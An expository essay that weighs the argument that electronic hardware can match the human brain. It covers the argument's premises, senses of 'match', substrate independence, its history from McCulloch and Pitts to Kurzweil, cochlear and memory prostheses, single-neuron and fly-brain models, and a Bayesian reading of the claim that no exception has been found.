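# Can hardware match the human brain? The argument from the lack of any function silicon cannot duplicate

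## The argument and the terms it uses

Since the first electronic computers, neuroscientists, computer scientists and philosophers have disputed whether electronic hardware can match the human brain. One popular argument is that it can, because nobody has found an essential function of the brain that silicon could not duplicate. Proponents add that electronic hardware is faster than living tissue, so neural tissue will in time become uncompetitive. They conclude that people will then fall behind their machines or merge with them, and that those who merge may lose something. Roboticists and inventors gave the argument its familiar form in the 1980s and 1990s, though parts of it go back to 1943.

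### Neurons and chips

A human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, the cells that do its signalling, with some 100 trillion connections between them, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK*. Most of these connections are synapses, narrow gaps between one cell and the next. A neuron releases neurotransmitter molecules into the gap, and they act on the branching arms, or dendrites, of its neighbour. Some excite the neighbour and others inhibit it. If the excitation is strong enough, the neighbour produces a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels down its long fibre, the axon, and triggers the release of neurotransmitter at the far end. Much of learning consists of changes in the strength of these connections.

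A neuron is only partly like a switch. Each spike either happens or doesn't, but the rate of firing can carry a quantity. For example, maggots have a neuron, with 130 inputs and 200 outputs, that responds when the body stretches too far and fires more the further it stretches. Neuromodulators, a slower class of chemical signal, spread across regions of the brain and change how those regions behave over seconds to minutes. The human brain runs on about 20 watts.

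A silicon chip is a dense array of transistors, microscopic switches that turn currents on and off. Engineers wire the transistors into circuits that add, compare and store numbers, and a program sets the order of these operations. The same chip can do a different job with a new program. In *After Life*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1989) wrote that neurons switch less than a thousand times per second, while the computer components of his day switched billions of times per second.

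### The premises

With its joints showing, the argument has six steps.

1. No one has found an essential function of the brain that silicon could not duplicate.
2. Therefore no such function exists.
3. Therefore hardware can match the brain.
4. Electronic hardware is faster than neural tissue, and it improves faster.
5. Therefore neural tissue becomes uncompetitive.
6. Therefore people merge with machines or fall behind them.

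Two of these are empirical: the report that no exception has turned up, and the claim about speed. Observation could overturn either once the terms are clear. A brain function is essential, here, if a person's thought, behaviour or experience would change in kind without it. The qualifier is needed because brains also regulate temperature and blood pressure, and a machine without blood presumably does not need to do the latter. But if a defender of the argument waits to see what silicon cannot do and then calls that inessential, the opening premise becomes impossible to refute. Someone has to say in advance which functions count, and biology does not yet supply the list. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attempts to model whole brains, treats the question of which biological details a faithful copy would need as central and open.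 Its candidates include neuromodulators, direct electrical junctions between cells, and glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells.

The strength of the inference from "none found" to "none exists" depends on how hard people have looked and whether they would have recognised an exception. The physiologist Dennis Bray (2011) came close to making this inference when he wrote that, given the progress of machines, "one would be rash to declare that any particular function is permanently beyond reach." His claim is weaker than the second premise, because a person may decline to call something impossible without holding that it is possible.

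The conclusion that hardware can match the brain requires two further assumptions. The first is that a machine able to duplicate each function separately could perform all of them together, at a feasible size and cost. The second is that engineers will manage to build what physics permits. Neither assumption follows from the fact that no one has found a function silicon cannot duplicate.

The step to the claim that tissue is uncompetitive is an economic one. Something is uncompetitive if it costs more than a rival for the same output, so that buyers, or natural selection, favour the rival. A very fast machine may still be too expensive to compete. Moravec (1998) made this point in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* The best supercomputers of 1998 cost tens of millions of dollars, and he asked why anyone would tie one up to produce a single imitation human when millions of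 inexpensive originals were available. He concluded that nobody would have an economic reason to build a humanlike machine until it was cheaper than a person, and he suggested a price of around $1,000 for its "brain". The argument therefore needs a premise about price between the fourth and fifth steps, which popular statements of it tend to leave out.

The last step mixes economics with a forecast about what people will choose. "Merging" covers several procedures: implants that link a living brain to a computer; neural replacement, which exchanges neurons step by step for artificial parts that do the same job; and uploading, which means scanning a person's brain and running a working copy of it as that person's continuation. "Fall behind" is vaguer, since it might mean earning less, having less power, or being unable to follow what the machines are doing, and a person could suffer one of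 these without the others.

### Three senses of "match"

The word "match" in the third premise has at least three meanings, and the argument looks stronger than it is when a reader confuses them. In a performance match, a machine does the same tasks as well as a person, by whatever means. In a functional match, it reproduces the causal organisation that lets the brain do its tasks, at some stated level of detail. In an experiential match, it has conscious experience like that of the brain it copies.

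IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The win showed that a machine could match a grandmaster at chess, but very little about whether it could match his other abilities, such as holding a conversation or finding his way home. According to Moravec, Deep Blue's special-purpose chips processed chess moves as fast as a general-purpose computer running at 3 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second), but the machine had only about a thousand MIPS for any other work.

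Whether Deep Blue was a functional match for a human grandmaster depends on how finely the two are described. At a coarse level, both considered possible moves, looked ahead and weighed the results. At a finer level they had little in common, since the machine searched enormous numbers of positions and a grandmaster examines a few lines that long experience has taught them to notice. At the level of neurons there is no resemblance at all. A claim of functional match is therefore meaningless unless it specifies a level. *Will AI Succeed?* quotes a 1995 passage in which Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, held that programs had already been simulating the processes of human thinking "at a symbolic level" for 35 years. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed a functional match at a lower level.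 He argued that engineers need not copy each neuron, because they can replace sizeable clusters of neurons with algorithms that do the same work.

Deep Blue's win over Kasparov in 1997 is no evidence either way about whether the machine experienced anything. In Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), Kurzweil conceded that no objective test can determine consciousness and that observers can measure only its correlates, such as behaviour. He still expected people to accept machines' claims to have feelings, for the practical reason that the machines would get angry otherwise.

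Bray distinguished performance from function in 2011. He found it "more problematic" to say how closely the inner workings of automata resemble those of the brain, because engineers design most intelligent machines for efficiency. The economic steps of the argument need only a performance match, since an employer who wants good chess analysis or good accounts has no reason to care how the machine produces them. Merging with machines also requires a functional match, because a replacement for part of a patient's brain must exchange signals with the remaining tissue as the original part did. If she hopes to go on having experiences afterwards, she needs an experiential match too. Evidence from chess programs, or from any machine that does a job well, can therefore support the claim that brains will lose their market without supporting the claim that people could safely move into the machines.

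### Simulation and emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues draw a similar distinction between simulating a brain and emulating it, which they adopt from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation. Given the same inputs and starting conditions, a simulation matches the brain's outputs without necessarily reproducing their internal causes. An emulation matches the outputs by reproducing the brain's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of biophysical detail.

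Their example is a large language model (a program that learns the statistical patterns of text) trained on one person's diary. The model picks up the writer's style and opinions and may imitate both convincingly. If someone asks it about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make up something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the actual trace of the memory, or report that there was none. A diary holds far less information than it would take to determine the state of the writer's brain, and many different brains could have produced the same pages. A simulation can therefore do well on material like its training data and fail on anything new.

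In practice, the difference between simulation and emulation is a matter of degree. Zanichelli and colleagues rate models on several scales, including the accuracy of the connectome (the map of which neurons connect to which, down to single synapses), the variety of cell types, the capacity of connections to change, and the handling of neuromodulators. They reserve "whole brain" for models with at least 90% of the original's neurons. They also set a minimum standard, "minimal brain emulation", below which a model counts as a simulation. They add that meeting this standard does not necessarily make a model accurate, since how well its predictions fit the living brain is measured separately.

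By these definitions, a good simulation gives a performance match, at least on familiar tasks, and a good emulation gives a functional match at the level its builders chose. Neither definition includes experience. Older writers use the terms more loosely. When Simon wrote that programs "simulate" human thinking, he meant that they go through the same steps, which is closer to emulation at a very coarse level of detail.

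### Does the material matter?

The third premise rests on substrate independence, the thesis that a mind can exist in any material that supports the right organisation. A substrate is the physical material in which a process runs, such as living cells or silicon chips. The corresponding thesis about computers is widely accepted. In Scientific American in January 1990, the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland explained that, to the classical school of AI, the physical material of a symbol-manipulating machine had nothing essential to do with the function it computed, because the program determined that function. The same program gives the same answers on valves or transistors. Substrate independence extends this point from computations to minds, which is safe only if whatever makes a brain a mind is also a matter of organisation.

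Computational functionalism is the stronger and more specific view that carrying out the right computation is enough for having a mind, including consciousness. Someone could accept the weaker thesis but reject this one, holding that a mind requires physical parts that act on one another as neurons do, whatever they are made of, and that a program that only calculates those interactions does not have them. On that view, artificial neurons could sustain a mind, but an ordinary computer running a brain model could not. The philosopher John Searle objects to computational functionalism on the grounds that running a program never amounts to understanding. The dispute does not matter to someone who only wants hardware to match the brain's performance, because a chess move is equally good whatever produced it.

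An essay in The New Atlantis objects that writers on AI habitually describe the mind as software and the brain as hardware or "substrate", but seldom justify the comparison by reference to how computers work. The objection has some merit, because calling the brain a substrate already suggests that something else could take its place, which is the point in dispute.

### Who made the argument, and who resisted it

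In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the neuron as a logic device, either on or off, and argued that networks of such devices could perform simple calculations. If neurons do logic, then other things that do logic might do what neurons do. The model has turned out to be inaccurate as biology. The historian Matthew Cobb told Quanta Magazine that it is "complete rubbish", because nervous systems are not wired like that. A defender of the argument can accept this, since a chip may still be able to imitate a more complicated neuron, but can no longer simply equate a neuron with a switch.

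In 1950, Alan Turing proposed that a machine should count as intelligent if it could converse by typed messages so that nobody could tell it from a person. Early optimists also relied on the generality of computers. Perry (2009), in *The Tumultuous History of the Search for Artificial Intelligence*, cites the Church–Turing thesis, a conjecture implying that a general-purpose computer can do every computational task that a human can effectively do. The thesis does not settle whether everything a brain does is a computational task. When some critics held that no laws govern human behaviour, Turing replied that no search could entitle anyone to say, "We have searched enough. There are no such laws." By the same reasoning, failing to find a function that silicon cannot duplicate does not prove that none exists.

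The premises about speed and merging come from Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. In *After Life*, an article he adapted from it, he estimated the computing power of the brain from that of the retina and then considered how people might keep up with machines. Otherwise, he suggested, they faced a long life spent "staring stupidly" at machines that explained their discoveries in baby talk. He rejected genetic engineering because improved humans would still think with slow neurons, which would make an engineered superhuman "just a second-rate kind of robot". He proposed surgery instead. A robot surgeon scans the outermost layer of a conscious patient's brain and writes a program that models it. The patient holds a button that substitutes the program's signals for those of the tissue. If pressing it makes no difference, the surgeon connects the program permanently, removes the tissue and repeats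 the process on the next layer. When the skull is empty, the mind has, by Moravec's account, moved to the computer, where it can run a thousand times faster.

Daniel Crevier, an engineer who worked on image processing, closed his 1993 history of AI with the same prospects. Perry describes three scenarios in its final chapter: a "colossus" in which machines take over and people become dependents or disappear, a "big brother" in which machines erode privacy and choice, and a "blissful" outcome in which implants and uploading might make individuals immortal. Crevier declined to say which was most likely, though he sympathised with the optimists. He predicted that computers would acquire common-sense reasoning by around 2020, according to Publishers Weekly's *AI*, a review that likened the book to "a sermon preached to believers". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, also treated hardware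 as a precondition in *Technological Singularity*, where he thought it probably foolish to expect machine minds before computers were as powerful as the brain.

Kurzweil gave the argument its largest audience, starting with *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 1999. That March, he told The Christian Science Monitor's *Mapping the pace of artificial intelligence* that stopping computer technology "would mean repealing basic realities of economic competition". His 2008 article in Scientific American adds that, apart from any advantage in speed, one machine can pass on what it has learned to billions of others, whereas a person who learns French cannot transfer that learning to someone else. He expected people to merge with their technology before the end of the century. He borrowed openly from Moravec but somewhat loosely. *Reinventing humanity* turns Moravec's remark about genetically engineered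 superhumans into a claim that we "will always be 'second-class robots'" as long as we stay biological.

The argument's critics were mostly people who study brains or minds professionally, along with a few computer scientists. Many of them conceded more than one might expect. Searle and Hubert Dreyfus, among the harshest philosophical critics of AI, both accepted that a computer could in theory simulate a brain, but disputed what the simulation would amount to. Lanier, in *Mindless Thought Experiments*, complained that since no existing computer seems conscious, the case for machine consciousness rests on imagined procedures such as replacing neurons one at a time with silicon.

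AI researchers had professional reasons to like the argument. If the brain's material is irrelevant, a programmer can study thinking without waiting for neuroscience to explain the brain. If Moravec was right that AI programs improve as fast as researchers' machines do, the industry's steady progress in hardware would also advance AI. Some researchers had a more personal stake. Crevier and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky were both members of Alcor, an organisation that preserves the dead at low temperature in the hope of reviving them. Anyone with that hope has good reason to care whether a mind can run on something other than its original brain. None of this counts against the argument, but it may help explain why the people who repeated it gave its weaker steps so little scrutiny. They had also seen programs overcome one supposed limit after another, though more slowly than the pioneers had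 promised. Arthur Samuel's checkers program learned to beat him, a chess program reached grandmaster level in 1988, and another beat Kasparov nine years later.

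## Brain functions that machines have reproduced

How strong the argument's first premise is depends partly on what silicon has already duplicated. Engineers and neuroscientists have built electronic substitutes for part of the ear, models of single neurons and models of whole insect brains. AI companies have built programs that do much of what people do with their brains, without copying brains. These achievements match the brain in different senses, and some that are impressive in one sense are poor in another.

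### Devices that stand in for nervous tissue

In a healthy ear, sound vibrates a membrane inside the cochlea, the coiled organ of hearing. High notes shake one end of the membrane most and low notes the other, and hair cells along it turn the movement into signals in the auditory nerve. Many deaf people have lost hair cells but still have part of the nerve. A cochlear implant replaces the function of the hair cells by stimulating the nerve directly. Surgeons have fitted these implants since the 1970s.

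*The perception of emotion in music by people with hearing loss* describes how a cochlear implant turns sound into stimulation. A microphone behind the ear picks up sound, and a processor evens out its loudness and splits it into frequency bands. In each band, the processor extracts the envelope, the relatively slow rise and fall in the sound's strength. It compresses the envelope and uses it to set the strength or duration of a train of electrical pulses. A coil on the scalp transmits the result through the skin to a second coil, which sends each band's pulses to one of a row of electrodes inside the cochlea. Each electrode stimulates the stretch of membrane that would normally respond to its band, as *Overcoming the Challenge of Singing Among Cochlear Implant Users* explains, so the device follows the ear's own layout of pitch.

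*Can Music Enhance Working Memory and Speech in Noise Perception* reports that cochlear implant users can understand speech very well in a quiet room but struggle with speech in noise and with music. They can follow rhythm because it is carried by the envelope, the changes in a sound's loudness over time. They perceive pitch, melody and timbre (the quality that distinguishes a violin from a flute) poorly. *Music Enjoyment in Hearing Loss* attributes this to a shortage of channels. An implant has about 12 to 22 electrodes, whereas a normal ear has tens of thousands of nerve cells to carry the signal. Current from each electrode also spreads into the areas served by neighbouring electrodes, which blurs the frequency bands together.

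Faster pulses do not make up for the missing electrodes. *Effects of selective stimulation of apical electrodes on temporal pitch perception* reports that users hear a rising pitch as the pulse rate on one electrode increases, but only up to about 300 to 500 pulses per second. People with normal hearing can follow such cues to substantially higher rates, and nobody fully understands why implant users cannot. Early surgery does not close the gap either. *Low-frequency pitch coding* compared children with implants and children with typical hearing, and found large differences in how well they perceived music and recognised speech in noise. All the children with implants had received them early, but their age at implantation still made a difference.

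The cochlear implant is close to a performance match on one important task, following speech in quiet, but well short of one on others. It is a functional match only in outline, because it keeps the ear's arrangement of pitch by place but drops most of the fine detail. It is no evidence of an experiential match, since the user's experience of sound still arises in a living brain. The implant renders music poorly because it must reach the nerve through a couple of dozen electrodes. This is not a limit of silicon, since an ordinary chip can split sound into thousands of bands. Anyone who hopes to merge with a machine will face the same difficulty on a much larger scale.

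Memory is more relevant to the argument. The hippocampus, a structure deep in each side of the brain, helps form new memories, and signals cross it from its CA3 region to its CA1 region. Theodore Berger and Dong Song at the University of Southern California developed a mathematical model that predicts the spikes in CA1 from those in CA3. A team under Robert Hampson at Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center then tested the model in people. Beck (2018) gives the universities' account of the trial in *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds*.

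The eight patients had epilepsy, and surgeons had already placed electrodes in their brains to find where the seizures began. Each patient looked at a simple image, such as a block of colour, waited while the screen went blank, and then picked the image out of four or five. Meanwhile the researchers recorded neurons in the hippocampus. They computed a firing pattern for each patient from the recordings of correct answers, then played it back as electrical stimulation while the patient repeated the task. Performance improved by 37% over baseline, and by 35% in a second test, in which patients had to recognise photographs up to 75 minutes after seeing them. Random stimulation in the same study left performance unchanged or made it worse, according to Roeder, She and colleagues (2024), in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*. This suggests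 that the benefit came from the pattern and not simply from the current.

Hampson described the stimulation "not as a replacement for innate memory function, but as a boost to it". This greatly limits the trial's support for the argument, because the patients' own hippocampi were still working and the trial could not show whether the model would be enough without them.

Later work by the same group has not settled the matter. In *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients*, Roeder, Riley and colleagues (2022) analysed 25 patients and found that patterned stimulation improved recall. However, the researchers sorted the patients by history of head injury only after the tests. They also excluded all trials with pictures of buildings, because one of their two kinds of stimulation always made performance worse on those. They argued that the category mixed houses with bridges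 and arenas and may not have corresponded to anything coherent in the patients' brains, but excluding it still makes the result look better.

Roeder and colleagues' 2024 trial was more ambitious because it tried to strengthen memories of particular kinds of thing. Each of its 14 patients received a fixed stimulation pattern for each of five categories: animals, buildings, plants, tools and vehicles. There was enough data to analyse 67 combinations of patient and category. Memory improved significantly in nine and worsened significantly in five. Across all categories, three patients did better with stimulation and four did worse. When the researchers deliberately used the pattern for the wrong category, performance rose in seven combinations and fell in nine, so the patterns were less specific to their content than the team had intended.

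Nearly all the gains came from patients with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain, which might indicate whom the device could help. But each combination included only six or seven trials with the matching pattern, and the researchers estimated their statistical power at about 10%, so they would miss a real effect about nine times out of ten. A study with so little power cannot confirm or refute the 2018 result. *Advances in neuroprostheses*, a review of the field, calls memory prostheses "still largely exploratory" because the mechanisms of human memory remain incompletely understood. These devices are meant to reproduce the function of one pathway in the brain, but nobody has yet shown that a device can do that pathway's work alone.

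### A single neuron

A prosthesis deals with many cells at once, and its designers don't have to specify exactly what each one does. A stricter test is to predict every spike that a single neuron produces. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, attempted this using a detailed computer model of a rat pyramidal cell, one of the large branching neurons of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. The model reproduces the shape of the dendrites and the behaviour of the membrane, and solves thousands of equations to follow the voltage from moment to moment.

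The researchers sent random patterns of input spikes into this model and recorded its output. They then trained a deep neural network, a program made of layers of simple adjustable units, to predict from the same inputs whether the cell would fire in each millisecond. They first tested this method on the textbook simplification of a neuron, which adds up its inputs and fires when the total crosses a threshold. A network with a single hidden unit imitated it almost perfectly.

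The pyramidal cell was much harder to reproduce. The team tried many ordinary networks, deep and wide, without finding a good fit. They succeeded with a seven-layer temporally convolutional network with 128 channels per layer. This type of network scans the recent history of its inputs. The journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), reports that five to eight layers were needed and that the network also worked on inputs very different from those in its training. Most of the successful networks used about 1,000 artificial neurons for one biological neuron, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* (2021). Beniaguev had expected three or four layers to be enough.

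Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, molecules on the dendrites that respond to a neurotransmitter and pass more or less current depending on the local voltage. The effect of one synapse therefore depends on the activity of nearby synapses, and a branch of the dendrite can respond to a particular combination of inputs instead of just adding them up. When the researchers removed these receptors from the model cell, a network with one hidden layer could imitate it.

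The fit was good, but Quanta Magazine's figure of "99% accuracy" needs careful interpretation. In the 2020 version, the score for predicting spikes was 0.991, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. This score measures how reliably the network rates a millisecond with a spike higher than one without. A neuron is silent in most milliseconds, so a network that wrongly predicted a spike in 1% of the silent ones would produce about ten false spikes every second.

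The cell is clearly more complex than the switch that McCulloch and Pitts took a neuron to be. But a standard machine-learning program learned the cell's behaviour and ran several orders of magnitude faster than the equations it replaced. Imitating a neuron therefore takes more computation than imitating a switch, but it is possible. London warned that the figure of 1,000 does not mean a neuron is 1,000 times as complex as an artificial one, since nobody knows how a network's size relates to the complexity of what it imitates.

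A more serious limitation is that the work compares one computer model with another, as the neuroscientist Grace Lindsay told Quanta Magazine. Nobody can yet record all of a real neuron's inputs and outputs together, so the network could not be trained on a living cell. If the rat-cell model leaves something out, the network will leave it out too, and its score will not drop.

The network had to predict a cell's electrical response over short periods, but not how the neuron itself changes as it works. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, list some of the processes involved: activity switches genes on and off, receptors move, and cells form new synapses and eliminate unused ones. Learning depends on such changes. If a chip reproduced a neuron's spikes for a second but did not change as the neuron would, it would be a poor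 replacement after a week.

The study supports a functional match at the level of one cell's inputs and outputs, if the biophysical model is right. The match does not extend to the inside of the cell, because the network's layers do not correspond to branches of the dendrite. That would not matter to someone replacing neurons one at a time, as long as each substitute sent the right spikes at the right times.

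### Worms, fish and flies

A model of a brain must capture how the neurons are connected as well as how each one works. The worm *C. elegans* is the obvious place to start because it has only about 300 neurons. Researchers published its connectome in 1986 and now have about ten complete reconstructions of its nervous system. Zanichelli and colleagues report that current models combine the worm's neurons, body and surroundings in one simulation and reproduce some basic behaviours.

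Critics of brain emulation often point out that there is still no working emulation of the worm *C. elegans*, decades after its wiring diagram was first published. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, replies that researchers lack the necessary data. A connectome does not fully determine how strongly each neuron affects the next or how quickly it recovers after firing. Researchers need to record active neurons to find out, which is difficult because the worm's head swings by nearly twice its own width each second as it crawls, and its body bends into shapes that no current algorithm can track. The best recordings capture about half the neurons of an immobilised worm for a few minutes, and less than a third in one that moves freely.

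The reply is fair as far as hardware goes. Schons estimates that a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, several times as many as the worm has, so computing power cannot be what the worm model lacks. But the reply also means that the worm does not yet support the claim that silicon can duplicate a nervous system. Researchers won't know whether data was all the model lacked until they have the missing data and see whether the model works.

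The fruit fly has supplied better evidence. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published a model of all the roughly 140,000 neurons in the fly's brain, connected according to the connectome. According to Schons, the researchers sent simulated sugar signals into the model's taste neurons and let activity spread through the network. Each model neuron's response depended on its inputs, the strengths of the connections, and whether each connection was excitatory or inhibitory. This activity agreed reasonably well with recordings from real flies. The model also reproduced the activity behind a single act of feeding and of grooming, which the team checked against the brains of living flies.

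Nobody trained the network on examples of feeding flies, as an AI company would train a program on text. Much of the model's behaviour came from the wiring, which suggests that much of what this part of the brain does comes from its pattern of connections, as substance-neutral views of the mind would predict. For a few circuits, the model also matches the brain's function at the level of connections and firing.

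The model reproduced a few circuits, which is still far from reproducing a whole fly. Most of its neurons were silent so as not to interfere with the feeding response, and the virtual fly did not fly, court, sing or learn, as living flies do. Living flies also differ in temperament. Schons concedes that no existing model of any animal has all the components he thinks a viable emulation would need, which include hormones and connections that change with experience. He is sympathetic to the field, which makes the admission more credible. He and Shiu both co-wrote the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues, which rated models on ten scales and found none that scored highly on all of them.

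Researchers have made similar progress in modelling single circuits of the larval zebrafish, a transparent animal a few millimetres long. One group of models uses the wiring to predict activity in the circuit that holds the eyes steady. In others, a simulated fish swims along with its moving simulated surroundings, as real fish do. Researchers can record activity in about 80% of this animal's brain, far more than in a mouse. However, the usual method tracks calcium inside the cells and is generally too slow to register individual spikes.

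Zanichelli and colleagues say the field has no standard criteria for judging whether a complete brain emulation is accurate. Quite different parameter settings can make a model fit the same recordings, so matching recorded activity is not enough. A better test would interfere with both the animal and the model, for instance by silencing the same neuron in each, and compare what happens next. Linssen and Koene would also test the emulated individual's skills across many domains. They work for a foundation that promotes uploading and treat its feasibility as an axiom, but the standard they propose is demanding. They point out that a reconstruction of a fly larva's brain missed some synapses, and that similar errors in a person's connectome could erase or distort memories. A model with such errors might behave like a normal brain but not like the brain it copied.

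### Matching the task without copying the brain

The machines with the widest range of abilities were not designed as models of a brain. Large language models write prose and computer code, translate, and answer questions on most subjects people study. They can also hold a conversation, which Deep Blue could not. Schons compares them to aeroplanes, which fly with jet engines and metal frames rather than feathers.

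It is hard to say what such programs reproduce. In his essay, Schons denies that they are brain simulators, because their architecture is unlike the brain's. In a May 2026 article published by the Allen Institute, a neuroscience research organisation in Seattle, he says that "in a sense" they are, because they replicate certain aspects of human behaviour. The two remarks are consistent if the first concerns a functional match and the second a performance match. The second remark agrees with the definition of simulation in the survey he co-wrote.

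Machines that match human performance support the first premise. Many people once thought that conversation or chess required something no machine could have, and each time a program masters such a task, there is one fewer candidate for a function that machines cannot reproduce. But this shows only that the task can be reproduced. Writing a convincing letter about grief does not settle whether grief itself has a counterpart in silicon, so critics can reasonably react quite differently to a program that does it, depending on whether they care about performance or experience.

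People still need less data than machines do to learn. Language models had to take in something like the whole internet before they became useful, as Schons observes, while a child learns to talk from a few years of listening to the people nearby. The Allen Institute also counts the brain among the most energy-efficient systems in the world, and hopes that copying its methods could make AI learn more efficiently and use less power. Both advantages matter to the later step about competition, but neither is an exception to the first premise, because a machine that learns inefficiently may still end up with the same ability.

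### Mammals

No one has produced a validated emulation of any mammal's brain. The mouse has about 70 million neurons, roughly 500 times as many as the fly, and researchers have so far modelled only parts of its brain. The Allen Institute cites a model of 230,000 neurons in the visual cortex, about a third of one per cent of the mouse's total.

Maps of the brain's anatomy are almost as incomplete. The largest piece of mouse brain reconstructed in full detail is one cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. People have checked the computer's tracing for only a small fraction of these cells. In a comparable piece of human cortex, Zanichelli and colleagues count 104 fully checked neurons out of about 16,000. A team at Fudan University has simulated as many neurons as a human brain contains, but had to guess at the wiring from a brain scan far too coarse to show single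 cells.

Mapping the brain's wiring is also easier than recording its activity, because researchers can preserve dead tissue and take as long as they like to map it. They have to record activity while the animal is alive, and at present they can follow about a million neurons at once in a mouse, but only slowly and near the surface of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues expect whole-brain recording of single cells in mammals to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. They propose learning how to predict what a neuron does from its shape, connections and molecules in flies and fish, and then applying those rules to mammals. Nobody knows yet whether usable rules exist, or whether those of a fly would hold for a mouse.

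Even so, people in the field have grown more confident. The Allen Institute reports estimates of three to eight years for full emulations of the zebrafish and fruit fly brains, and a few decades for a human one. The scientists who made these estimates work on brain emulation and want others to fund it. The shorter forecasts will be easy to check. If complete models of the fly learn, court and respond to damage as flies do, the case for a functional match will rest on a whole animal for the first time. If the models fail even with complete data, the brain may have a function that nobody had thought to list.

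## What the lack of a known exception shows

The argument starts from the premise that nobody has found an essential function of the brain that silicon could not duplicate. This can be true even though engineers have not duplicated every function they know of. No device can yet do the hippocampus's work alone, and no model of an animal learns as the living animal does. Most of what brains do has not been reproduced, but nobody has shown that it can't be.

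The lack of a known exception is little evidence by itself. No exception was known in 1900 either, because nobody had built an electronic computer to test. The lack matters now because people have since tried to duplicate the brain's functions in silicon.

Turing (1950) tried out an early version of the argument by comparing the mind to an onion. When people explain some operation of the mind mechanically, they call it a skin and strip it off to look for the real mind underneath. If they keep finding skins until nothing is left, the whole mind is mechanical. Turing did not claim that this was convincing, and called it one of several "recitations tending to produce belief". Explaining some operations mechanically doesn't show that the rest can be explained the same way. He also thought that people who called machines inherently limited were generalising from the machines they had seen, much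 as most English children decide that everybody speaks English. The same warning applies to optimists who generalise from the functions that machines have reproduced so far, which are presumably the easier ones.

### The inference in numbers

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much an unsuccessful search should count. Let p be the probability, before anyone considers the research, that an exception exists. Let d be the chance that research would have found it by now if it does. There are two ways to have found nothing. Either an exception exists and research missed it, which has probability p(1 − d), or there is none, which has probability 1 − p. The probability that an exception exists even though nobody has found one is therefore

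p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p).

Suppose p is 0.3. If research would very probably have found an exception, with d at 0.9, the result is 0.03/0.73, or about 4%. If research had little chance of finding one, with d at 0.1, the result is 0.27/0.97, or about 28%, only slightly below the 30% from before the search. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured either quantity. The formula assumes that researchers never report an exception that doesn't exist.

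The prior matters as much as the search. A sceptic who starts with a prior of 80% and grants that the search was thorough (d = 0.9) ends at about 29%, almost the same as the person with the 30% prior and the poor search. Two people can therefore agree about everything neuroscience has found and still disagree about the second premise.

A single value of d also ignores that some exceptions would be much easier to find than others. Suppose the 30% is split equally between conspicuous exceptions, which research would find nine times in ten, and obscure ones, which it would find one time in ten. After an unsuccessful search, the total falls to about 18%, nine-tenths of which is for obscure exceptions. Further research of the same sort would mostly rule out exceptions that people already considered unlikely.

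### What research could have found

The value of d depends on what "match" means. It is probably high for performance on familiar tasks, because companies spend heavily on making machines write, calculate and converse, and people would notice a task that machines kept failing. It is close to zero for experience because, as Kurzweil conceded, there is no objective test for consciousness. When d is zero, the formula returns p, so the lack of a known exception is no evidence about experience.

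How much the lack of a known exception shows about a functional match depends largely on how closely researchers have observed working brains. Zanichelli and colleagues know of no organism in which researchers have recorded more than 90% of the neurons individually and simultaneously. The recordings that come closest, in worms and larval zebrafish, often sample activity only 1 to 30 times per second and last minutes to hours. Recordings of single cells in people come from clinical settings and cover extremely small volumes. Chemical signals are even harder to follow, because researchers have sensors for only a small fraction of the hundreds of neuromodulatory signals known in these animals. Zanichelli and colleagues also estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 including those in overlapping fields. All of them could easily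 have missed an exception that depended on an obscure neuromodulator or on slow changes over months.

However, neuroscience is a much larger field than brain emulation, and researchers can notice a strange function without trying to emulate it. Physiologists have studied single neurons for about a century and have explained a great deal of what they saw with ordinary chemistry and electricity. This makes a large exception in single cells unlikely, though it is weaker evidence about what billions of cells do together.

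Even a direct test might fail to expose an exception. When a model's activity or behaviour differs from the animal's, Zanichelli and colleagues consider three explanations: the model lacks some structural detail, the recordings were too few to fix its parameters, or the modellers made poor choices. They do not list a function that silicon can't duplicate, which is reasonable while there are so many ordinary explanations. But such a function would at first look exactly like missing data, and researchers could tell the two apart only by supplying the data and seeing whether the model still failed. Zanichelli and colleagues propose something close to this for the worm, the zebrafish and the fruit fly: collect wiring, activity and molecular detail from the same individuals, and find out which of these data a faithful model needs. Until someone has done this, d for a functional match is probably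 nearer to 0.1 than to 0.9.

### The physical Church–Turing thesis

A defender of the argument could reason from physics instead of relying on a search for exceptions. If a computer can simulate any physical system, and the brain is a physical system, then a computer can simulate the brain. This reasoning doesn't require checking the brain's functions one at a time.

The premise about physical systems is easy to confuse with the Church–Turing thesis, which is far better established. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* explains that the original thesis is about effective methods, procedures that a person could in principle carry out by rote with pencil and paper. It holds that a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, can carry out every such procedure. This implies nothing about brains unless what a brain does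 is also such a procedure.

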